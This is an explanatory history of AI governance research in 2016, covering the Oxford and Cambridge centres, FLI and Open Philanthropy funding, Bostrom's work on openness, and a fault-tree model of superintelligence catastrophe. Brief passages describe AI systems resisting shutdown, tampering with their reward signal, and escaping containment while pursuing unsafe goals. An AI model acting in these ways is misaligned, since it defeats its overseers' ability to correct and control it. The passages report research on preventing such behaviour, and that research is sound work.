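# AI governance research organizations in 2016

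## What was AI governance research in 2016, and how large was it?

AI governance means the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The term also covers the study of these, which in 2016 people usually called "AI strategy" or "AI policy". Only a small community studied AI governance with very advanced AI in mind, and most of the money for that work went to one institute at the University of Oxford.

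That institute was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. FHI also led the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), a joint project with Cambridge. Cambridge also had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studied dangers that could kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a collaboration with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, ran the first large grants programme for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made AI risk a priority in 2016. Companies and their backers had also started OpenAI, a research laboratory, and the Partnership on AI, an association of large technology firms.

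### Strategy, safety and near-term policy

In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a 2017 careers guide, the FHI researcher Miles Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He chose "societal" over "governmental" because companies and researchers also make many of the decisions. AI strategy was the part of the subject that dealt with big-picture questions, such as whether a few actors or many should hold advanced AI, how open AI research should be, which problems researchers should take up first, and how rival developers could avoid an arms race.

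Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. If a technical researcher found a way to build a powerful system that never resists being switched off, a strategy researcher would ask whether a company racing a competitor would spend three extra months putting that method into its product, and what agreement or law might make it do so. This is why Brundage thought that bad handling of strategy could end in disaster even if the technical problem had a solution. The guide's open questions included which deployments of a powerful system developers should agree to treat as risky, and which agreements between developers anyone could enforce.

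Near-term AI policy dealt with systems already in use or close to it. Brundage's examples were liability for driverless cars, fairly small-scale job losses, biased algorithms and automated surveillance. Far more people worked on these issues than on long-term policy. Brundage estimated, without a count, that under 10% of AI policy work concerned highly capable future systems. The guide's list of places doing long-term work, which Brundage called nearly comprehensive, had eight entries after a later revision added a new centre.

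Brundage acknowledged that the line between near-term and long-term questions was blurry, since the long-term ones would become urgent if advanced AI arrived early. Some subjects, such as autonomous weapons, belonged to both categories. People also disagreed about where newcomers should put their effort. Someone working on driverless cars could be sure that the problem existed and could see whether a proposal helped, and the experience might carry over to later, more powerful systems. Brundage still favoured the long-term questions because the stakes were larger and so few people had worked on them.

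Because of that neglect, AI strategy researchers had no shared list of open problems. Technical researchers had one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. In early 2017, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with this community, asked "What even is AI strategy research?" and what skills it required. One reply suggested that SAIRC might write a list of open problems, and another recommended Bostrom's book.

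### Why interest had grown

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that machines might one day far exceed human intelligence and that people could find them very hard to control. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar 2017) dates the field's rapid growth from the book's publication. In January 2015, FLI published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed it, which probably made the subject easier to raise among computer scientists who had thought of it as science fiction.

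The US government began paying more attention to AI in 2016, but most of that attention went to subjects other than AI governance research. On 3 May, the White House science office announced four public workshops on AI (Darrow, *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). By October, when the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out, the office had held five workshops and received 161 responses to a public request for information. The report dealt at length with the workforce, fairness, cybersecurity, weapons, and the regulation of cars and drones.

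It also briefly discussed superintelligence. The Council's technology committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term worries about such systems "should have little impact on current policy". The committee argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the worries were justified, and that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding some research on the longer term.

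Much of AI strategy depended on rejecting the first step of the Council's argument. Brundage gave three reasons for starting early: solutions might take a long time to put in place, some questions were easier to settle before interests and opinions became fixed, and nobody could rule out a sudden advance. The Council's argument is strong for measures such as software security, which a government should want in any case. It is weaker for agreements among competing states or companies, because these take years to negotiate and a government that believed the fears would have had reason to begin sooner than one that did not. Still, the report recognised long-run risk as a proper subject for research, which was new for a White House document on AI. The White House's December follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), returned to the near term.

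### Counting the money

The best measure of the community's size is Farquhar's February 2017 estimate. FLI, one of the organizations counted, funded the project behind it. Farquhar used "AI safety" broadly to include strategy, ethics and outreach as well as technical work, and estimated total spending at $1.75m in 2014, $3.28m in 2015 and $6.56m in 2016. A version cross-posted from the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity, breaks these totals down by field.

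| Spending, $ millions | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics and outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety work, or that people in the field described that way, and tried to count only work aimed at existential risk from superintelligent machines. For organisations with wider interests, Farquhar estimated the relevant share of the budget. Farquhar excluded near-term AI policy, as well as mainstream computer science research on topics such as verification and transparency, even if it might prove useful. The strategy line therefore measures only the small part of AI policy research concerned with very advanced AI.

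Ten entries make up that line for 2016, totalling $1.50m, or 23% of all spending that year. FHI's own research on humanity's long-run prospects accounts for $0.70m and SAIRC for $0.50m. Farquhar called FHI and SAIRC together the only large-scale AI strategy centre in existence. The other eight entries are much smaller. A Harvard project on mechanism design (the study of rules that give self-interested parties good incentives) and a Michigan project on AI threats to the financial system received $0.07m each. CEA and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, received $0.04m each. Stanford received $0.03m for work on the transition to an AI economy, and Cornell received $0.01m. The forecasting project AI Impacts and a new Yale group on the global politics of AI received $0.02m each.

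The data don't list either Cambridge centre under strategy. CSER has no entry at all, so the total excludes anything it spent on AI in 2016, while CFI is listed under ethics with $0.05m. A fuller count would raise the figure for governance research somewhat and make the field look slightly less concentrated in a single Oxford institute.

Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the article's table shows a 61% rise, from $0.93m in 2015 to $1.50m in 2016. Farquhar updated the article on 7 February 2017, six days after it was first published, and may have revised the figures without changing the sentence about growth.

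The larger number also depends heavily on an assumption about timing. FLI awarded its grants in 2015, but universities spend grants slowly, so Farquhar assumed that grantees spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A $200,000 grant adds nothing to 2015 and $74,000 to 2016. Almost all of the eight small strategy entries are FLI grants on this schedule, and together the eight rise from zero in 2015 to $0.30m in 2016. Without them, strategy spending rises from $0.93m to $1.20m, or 29%. At least one of the zeros is doubtful, because Farquhar described the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute as a long-standing centre for AI strategy but entered nothing for it before 2016.

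Farquhar's main finding holds at either growth rate. Technical spending almost doubled in 2016, while strategy's share of total spending fell from 46% in 2014 to 28% in 2015 and 23% in 2016. Farquhar attributed this to the lack of a clear route for training people in non-technical work. One suggested remedy was a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy and policy.

Spending is a poor guide to the number of people, though. Farquhar assumed that each safety researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, and guessed from conversations how many there were. His estimate for industry in 2016 was $1.60m: $1.00m at Google DeepMind, $0.45m at OpenAI and $0.15m at Google Brain. That is equivalent to a little over five full-time researchers, yet it exceeds the table's total for all AI strategy research. On Farquhar's figures, a researcher who left a lightly funded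 non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much, but would not necessarily do ten times as much work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit doing mathematical work on AI safety, also outspent all strategy research, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75m.

Farquhar's count of organisations is less reliable than the totals. Farquhar reported more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, but the data behind the article contain only 45 entries, and several universities appear more than once. A reader asked for the list of 50 but received no answer.

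### Pledges and spending

The commitments announced at the time were much larger than these sums and made the field look rich. OpenAI had commitments of more than $1bn from the technology industry, as Brundage noted, and the Leverhulme Trust had promised CFI £10m over ten years.

Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work it funded was done, which gives very different figures. OpenAI's backers had pledged their $1 billion to a laboratory whose main business was building AI, and its safety research in 2016 comes to $0.45m, the cost of one and a half researchers. CFI's £10m works out at £1m a year, and a newly opened centre cannot spend even that until it has hired people. Farquhar expected CFI to spend $0.50m on this work in 2017 and warned that slow hiring at the new centres would hold the whole field back. Another worry was that the current academic grants to FHI and to FLI's grantees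 would run out in 2018.

The same gap between commitments and spending complicates any comparison with the present. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) put its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351m. This single funder's commitments were more than fifty times what Farquhar thought the entire field had spent in 2016. Grantees may take several years to spend the money, so the ratio for any one year's spending is probably lower. The $351m also includes no separate figure for governance research to compare with the $1.50m for 2016.

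## What did the Oxford and Cambridge centres do?

FHI received most of the money for AI strategy but was still small. According to its *Annual Review 2016*, it grew by a third that year, to about 24 people. These included support staff and research associates, some of whom had their main jobs elsewhere. A year earlier, when FHI had about 18 people, its parent body, the Oxford Martin School, claimed that it was the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI (*£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015). Only some of FHI's researchers studied AI governance, because it also worked on technical AI safety, biotechnology and the long-run future of humanity.

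The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC) began in 2015 with a $1.5m grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the case for the centre, which was that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come only after people were using them. SAIRC would therefore develop and test policies before superhuman AI existed.

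In practice, SAIRC also paid for some technical work. Its two hires in 2016, reported in the Future of Humanity Institute's (2016) summer update, were Miles Brundage, a policy research fellow, and Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who soon moved to DeepMind. Kumar lists only three publications for SAIRC, and one is a technical paper with DeepMind on how people can interrupt a learning system without it learning from the interruptions. So some of the $0.50m that Farquhar counted as SAIRC's strategy spending probably went to technical research.

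Brundage built a game-theoretic model of openness in AI and helped organise a workshop on the misuse of AI. The workshop took place in early 2017, with CSER and CFI as partners, and brought together more than 30 experts (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017).

Carrick Flynn, a project manager at FHI, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group. It studied relations between the great powers, the domestic politics of AI and national investment in the technology. By the end of 2016 it had a tiny budget but more people than FHI, with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers.

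### Bostrom on openness

FHI's most substantial strategy paper of the year was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which he finished in April 2016 and published in *Global Policy* in 2017. OpenAI had just made openness part of its name, and Bostrom knew of no academic work on whether openness in AI was good for the world.

He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and findings. He thought this did some good in the near term. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so releasing it for free lets more people use the best current methods, though the gain is small because the leading companies already published so much.

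The effects over a few years are harder to predict. A law forcing companies to share would weaken their incentive to fund research, since competitors could copy the results, but it would also reduce patent disputes and duplicated work. A single laboratory that chose to share would probably speed up the field. Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm over this period, mainly through economic growth, despite his concerns about weapons and surveillance.

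Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems in the long term. One is the control problem, which technical safety research tries to solve. The other is the political problem of ensuring that whoever controls the AI uses it for the common good.

His main worry about control was that openness would make the race closer. Suppose a safety method takes six months to build and test after the rest of a system works. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but if one with a two-month lead stops to do it, a less careful competitor may overtake it. Openness shortens leads because, once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. The same problem arises if safety makes a system less capable, for example if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. And the more developers there are close to the front,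 the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

The effect of openness on power is less clear. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agreed that openness made it less likely that one developer would keep the benefits for itself. But if some future technology makes destruction much easier than defence, every additional group with access to it adds to the danger. Bostrom's example was a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and very expensive to guard against. A singleton, his term for a world with a single decision-making authority at the top, could prevent its release, but openness makes a singleton less likely.

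It is also uncertain who would gain influence from openness. If computing power is what limits progress, it favours governments and rich companies, which can buy more computing power. If only one final idea is missing, a small group could add it to the shared stock of knowledge and win. Bostrom also doubted that multiple AI systems would reliably keep each other in check, since systems built from the same open code might all have the same flaw.

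Sharing safety methods, unlike sharing code, can make everyone's systems safer without bringing competitors closer to the leader. Bostrom thought it "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful here, because developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance, where tests give quick feedback. Openness about goals should also help, because a company that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to cut corners on safety to beat it. Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but might also make competitors race harder.

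Bostrom accepted that the case against open code was weaker for work done in 2016. If advanced AI was far off, anything published that year would have spread by the time it mattered. A laboratory could start open and become closed later, but then its early openness would not guarantee that it would eventually share the benefits.

The paper does not estimate the size of these effects. The case against open code is strong only if important safety work cannot be done until the system exists and the leading developer would use its lead to do that work. A closed laboratory might instead use the time to increase its advantage. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers disagreed about openness at the time, and many feared concentrating the power to create general AI in a few hands.

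### Policies for superintelligence

In December 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn released a working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. They assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century and asked which aims would then deserve more weight than they get today, regardless of a person's politics. The 2018 revision, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, groups these aims under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

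Efficiency covers making rapid progress, keeping AI safe, limiting disruption and avoiding catastrophic failures of cooperation, such as a race in which developers neglect safety. On allocation, Bostrom and colleagues argued that because everyone would bear the risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, everyone should receive some of the benefit.

Great wealth would also make generosity cheap. The authors calculated that if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of world output could give every person $40,000 a year. Even a slightly generous government could then do enormous good, so they thought ensuring at least some generosity was more important than raising the average level of generosity.

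The population proposals concern digital minds, which might be able to suffer and would be easy to copy. If such minds had votes, a political faction could win elections by copying its supporters. The proposals are to regulate the creation of new minds and protect them from mistreatment. The process proposals are that governments should understand the technology and be able to act much faster than treaty negotiations usually allow.

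Some of these aims conflict. Bostrom and colleagues wanted to avoid unnecessary concentration of power, but also wanted "some actor or actors" to be able to impose drastic measures, possibly including intensive global surveillance, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. Anyone with that ability would already hold extraordinary power. In *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a sympathetic reader found most of the paper reasonable but wrote that global surveillance "seems terrible on the face of it". Bostrom and colleagues said that turning their aims into concrete policies would take further work.

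### Asking AI researchers for forecasts

Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts and was an FHI research associate, completed a survey of AI researchers in 2016 with Dafoe, John Salvatier and others. They published it in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted researchers who had papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, about a fifth. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 10% chance of this within nine years.

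The forecasts depended heavily on the wording. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 122 years away, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The results are therefore better evidence that researchers took advanced AI seriously than evidence of when it would arrive. Bostrom and colleagues used them this way, to show that many in the field thought human-level AI more likely than not by about 2060.

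Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and got almost the same date for machines outperforming people at every task. In 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

### A proposal to Parliament

FHI's clearest contact with government in 2016 was through the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into robotics and AI. FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford policy group, submitted joint written evidence. FHI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt also appeared before the committee in May.

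Cotton-Barratt used DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo to explain why transparency mattered. The program had beaten one of the world's best players that March, but nobody really knew what made it the better player. He called for AI systems whose decisions people could understand, and told the committee that Britain led the world in research on these questions.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee largely agreed in its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016. It judged it too soon for regulations covering the whole sector but recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission would set out principles for developing and using AI and advise the government on any limits that needed regulation. Its members would include engineers, lawyers, philosophers,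 social scientists, and people from industry, charities and the public.

FHI and its partners had proposed a similar body, modelled on Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also cited a proposal from the innovation charity Nesta for a "Machine Intelligence Commission", and the campaign group Future Advocacy had suggested a Warnock-style body too. FHI's evidence probably helped, but the committee might well have recommended a commission without it.

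The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote that the government had announced plans that month to create the commission. No such commission seems to have opened at the Turing Institute. In November 2017 the government instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had a similar advisory role but sat within a government department.

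### The end of FHI

SAIRC's work led to the Governance of AI Program at FHI, which Bostrom and Dafoe directed together. By 2018 it was studying China's AI strategy, relations between companies and governments, and the worldwide distribution of AI talent and hardware. According to text added to Kumar's page that year, Jade Leung, one of the programme's researchers, told FLI that the team still lacked sufficiently "robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". The programme left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

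FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed growing administrative obstacles within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. By its own account, the faculty had stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The governance programme survived because it had by then been independent for almost three years.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

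CSER grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, according to a summer update by its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2016). Only one of the new researchers, Yang Liu, worked mainly on AI, studying decision theory for advanced systems. The others worked on subjects such as biological risks, disaster law, population ethics and methods for spotting new dangers early. The autumn workshops covered climate risk, bioengineering and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. AI was a smaller part of the programme, though CSER helped organise a workshop on AI, law and policy at a machine learning conference.

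Funding made it hard to build up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Most of its grants did not pay for administrators, and without new money its funding would end in September 2018. CSER thought it might hire one more researcher for AI strategy or forecasting if it could find a suitable candidate.

In December 2016 a donor comparing AI-risk organisations complained that CSER's website still showed no published research, several years after its founders had announced the centre. CSER replied that papers were in peer review and that it could not yet share them publicly. The summer update had listed one published CSER paper, on methods for forecasting catastrophic risks, and most of the centre's researchers had been there for less than a year. But donors had little to judge it by, and CSER could have posted drafts, as FHI did with Bostrom's paper on openness.

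CSER's largest contribution to AI governance in this period was helping to set up a second centre, CFI. CSER staff developed the proposal with a Cambridge humanities centre, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

CFI won its ten-year Leverhulme grant in December 2015. The philosopher Huw Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani led the centre from Cambridge. Bostrom led the Oxford branch, Murray Shanahan the Imperial College London branch, and Stuart Russell the Berkeley branch. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) stressed the length of the grant because it would let researchers expect lasting careers in a field that had mostly depended on short-term money.

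CFI had a broader scope than FHI's strategy work or CSER's work on catastrophic risk. It opened on 19 October 2016 with a speech by Stephen Hawking, and its first projects were to cover the regulation of autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, transparent algorithms and the effects of AI on democracy (University of Cambridge, 2016). Most of these subjects were at least partly near-term policy issues. The centre also planned work on technical safety and on forecasting AI development.

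Little of this research could happen in 2016. CFI planned to hire about ten postdoctoral researchers across its sites, but recruitment for the five Cambridge posts was not due to begin until late autumn, for an April 2017 start. The donor who had criticised CSER wondered whether a second centre in the same city would have the same trouble finding people.

Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, said in an interview with Armstrong (2017) in *AI* that specialists from different disciplines first had to learn "how to talk to each other". He also thought that a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops could deprive society of AI's benefits, and that this was as big a risk as the technology itself. Bostrom's paper on openness had given far more weight to the danger from the technology.

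Both Cambridge centres outlasted FHI. CSER found money to continue beyond 2018, and in November 2023 the university brought it and CFI together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. CFI's original ten-year grant, counted from the centre's launch, would have run until October 2026.

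## Who paid for the work, and why did Open Philanthropy make AI risk a priority?

Much of the new money in 2016 came from a $10m gift from Elon Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial. He committed the money in January 2015 after seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI distributed the first part through an open competition, offering about $6m for projects of up to three years. It invited proposals in economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science.

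Nearly 300 teams applied. After a review by outside experts, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 37 of them and announced grants of about $7m in July 2015, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI reserved the remaining $4m of Musk's money for the areas that proved most promising. The grants exceeded the planned $6m because Open Philanthropy added $1.186m. There were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*.

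Open Philanthropy also wanted a say in the selection. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and now the head of Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. In a review about eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before it offered its money. Six of the eight had gone fairly well in their first year. Open Philanthropy still thought its contribution had added little to the programme's wider effect on the field, since FLI would have gone ahead without the money.

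Most projects were due to start by September 2015, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid in yearly instalments and much of the work took place in 2016. FLI's *2016 Annual Report* reports spending of $2.6m that year, 84% of it on the research projects, and 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees. Most of the listed papers are about machine learning, logic and software verification, and only a handful deal with law, policy or strategy.

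### The policy and strategy grants

FLI's records give amounts for eight grants that were clearly about policy, strategy or forecasting.

| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | The SAIRC research centre | $1,500,000 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Heather Roff, Arizona State and Oxford | Human control of weapons | $136,918 |
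| Peter Asaro, The New School | Legal liability | $116,974 |
| Seth Baum, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Paths to superintelligence | $100,000 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Taxes and subsidies in an automated economy | $76,318 |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | A summit on AI and jobs, planned for 2017 | $69,000 |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Forecasting AI | $49,310 |

Together these grants total $2.23m, a little under a third of the $7.1m that FLI awarded. Without the grant to Bostrom's centre, the total is $0.73m, or about a tenth. Including a few borderline projects, such as an Oxford plan for a code of ethics for AI researchers, would raise the share somewhat.

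Asaro, a philosopher of technology, studied who should be held responsible when a machine acting on its own causes harm. He presented the problem at a Stanford symposium in March 2016, in a paper called *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. The people who build such a machine may be unable to predict what it will do, and the machine itself is not a legal person. For cars, a partial answer is strict liability, which means the carmaker pays for accidental harm whether or not it was careless, and so has a reason to build safer cars. *AI Researcher Peter Asaro* (Kumar, 2016) gives the example of Volvo, which intended to accept strict liability.

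War has no equivalent, because a civilian whom a weapon wrongly targets cannot sue, and a war crimes prosecutor has to prove intent. A program has no intent, and the commander who launched it may not have had any either. Asaro wanted commanders to show that they could control a system before using it, and thought governments should prohibit automating decisions to use lethal force. By the autumn of 2016 the grant had produced one paper and several talks, but not the book Asaro had promised.

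Governments at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had started using the phrase "meaningful human control" without settling what it meant, and delegates usually mentioned only two or three existing weapons as examples. According to *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016), Roff compiled a database of 284 systems from five leading exporting countries and coded each one for about 20 capabilities. She grouped these into three indices, which measured whether a weapon could move by itself, identify targets, and set goals and plan. Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few if any could set goals and plan. Roff found that the demand was for weapons that could learn and change their plans in use, which would raise scores on the third index.

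Roff also thought the military's usual promise, that a human would always be "in the loop", was unhelpful. Humans will always decide to use weapons, so the promise rules out almost nothing. With Richard Moyes of Article 36, a disarmament group, she wrote a paper for the April 2016 UN meeting in Geneva, where she also testified (ASU News, *Are we entering an age of killer robots?*, 2016). Roff and Moyes asked for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and enough time for the user to step in. In a later paper, summarised in Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control*, Roff went further, calling weapons that learn unacceptable because commanders could not know their likely effects.

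Roff's project had the most direct route to diplomats of any on the list. It is unclear whether it changed any government's position. FLI claimed that its 2015 open letter deserved some credit for the UN's decision to set up a formal expert group on these weapons, but it made no such claim for Roff's research.

Wallach used his grant to bring together people from different fields. *Silo-Busting*, his slides for a January 2017 conference, lists fields ranging from moral philosophy to forensics and robotics, whose members often did not know of each other's work. He planned three workshops with the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, and held the first in April 2016. A public event in New York followed on 9 December (video at *Can We Keep Artificial Intelligence Safe, Controllable, and Beneficial?*). The project's findings did not come out in 2016. Wallach's group discussed them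 at a 2018 event, recorded in Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Modelling a catastrophe

Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) tried to turn arguments about superintelligence into a model that a risk analyst could use. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) borrowed the fault tree, a diagram engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The analyst puts the disaster at the top, writes the events that could cause it below, and repeats this for each event. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

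In Barrett and Baum's tree, the disaster needs six things to be true together:

1. An AI that improves itself can become superintelligent.
2. People build such an AI.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

AND gates join all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. This makes the tree useful for sorting proposals by the condition they target. For example, restricting an AI to answering questions targets the third condition, while safety research may target the fourth. Barrett and Baum also considered boards that would review risky research, but noted that a board in one country could not inspect projects in another and might never learn of a secret one.

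The model contains no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought the numbers too uncertain to fill in without much more research. If each condition had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the risk would be 1 in 64, or under 2%. If each had a 90% chance, the risk would be 53%. People who agree on every branch of the tree could still disagree about whether the danger is remote or more likely than not.

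GCRI's proposal to FLI had promised estimates of how likely each step was and how much each remedy would help. By September 2016, GCRI had a draft of about 100 pages, which Baum hoped to publish as a book, and a plan to apply the model to a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Baum acknowledged that this was far from advice to governments, saying in *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (Kumar, 2016), "We're not exactly sure what policy we would want right now." *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies a similar problem with later studies of AI catastrophe, which describe how harm might come about but are hard to use for setting risk thresholds or choosing between policies.

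AI Impacts was smaller still. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), Katja Grace reported that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The project was estimating how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, and searching the history of other technologies for sudden jumps that might also happen in AI. FLI's small grant supported a project whose 2016 survey of machine learning researchers became one of the best-known results in the field.

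Open Philanthropy was less impressed by the policy grants as a group. In its review, it counted six policy and strategy projects, without naming them, and concluded that it would probably not have funded them directly. It had little confidence in this judgement because it had looked at them only briefly. It was also surprised by the low budgets of many projects, which averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost.

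### Karnofsky's case

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he judged the subject by the three tests Open Philanthropy applied to every cause: importance, neglectedness, and tractability, meaning how much further work would help.

Karnofsky's argument for the importance of AI risk began with "transformative AI", his term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, with moderate confidence, and was much surer that the chance was at least 1%. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but thought a dictator or terrorist could misuse the technology with catastrophic results. A catastrophe could also happen by accident,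 if a capable system pursued a goal that its programmers had specified badly and nobody noticed in time. He gave job losses lower priority for grants, because they would probably come gradually and more people were already studying them.

Karnofsky argued from expected value. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely, but he thought the stakes were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's work on American policy that they more than made up for a 90% chance of nothing transformative happening in 20 years. The expected value also depends on how likely a disaster is if transformative AI arrives and how much a grant made in 2016 could reduce that likelihood, and Karnofsky gave no figure for either.

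Karnofsky was more confident that the problem was neglected. AI research was large and well funded, but only a few organisations concentrated on its long-term risks. Most of these had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. Karnofsky wanted more institutions with real policy expertise to work out what governments, companies and researchers should do in different scenarios. The only other large private donor he knew of was Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI.

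A few months later, in January 2017, a group of donors launched the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27m, including $10m each from the Omidyar Network and the investor Reid Hoffman. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* describes its aim as bringing social scientists, lawyers, faith leaders and others into decisions about AI. That subject is much broader than transformative AI, so Karnofsky's claim still holds if read narrowly, but it was no longer true that hardly anyone with money cared about governing AI.

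Karnofsky's biggest doubt had long been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then researchers might have abandoned the methods of 2016, along with any safety work that depended on them. He changed his mind partly because he came to think the technology might arrive within 20 years. The objection was much weaker in that scenario, which was also the one that worried him most. Conversations with technical advisers also convinced him that some problems were worth solving no matter when the technology arrived. One was how to prevent a system trained with rewards from tampering with its reward signal instead of doing its job.

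His case for strategy work was weaker, and he described it as preliminary. He could list half a dozen open technical problems but had no similar list for policy. His fallback argument for both was that philanthropy is good at slowly building a field, so even if the early research proved useless, more people would be ready to work on the problem later.

### A bet of staff time

Karnofsky called the decision a larger bet than any other cause would get that year, but it was mainly a commitment of senior staff time. Open Philanthropy had plenty of money and few staff to give it away. AI risk also had few "shovel-ready" grants that staff could assess and approve quickly, which would normally have counted against a cause. Karnofsky thought a year of meeting researchers and looking for projects would leave Open Philanthropy much better placed to give later, and he promised a formal review after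 about a year.

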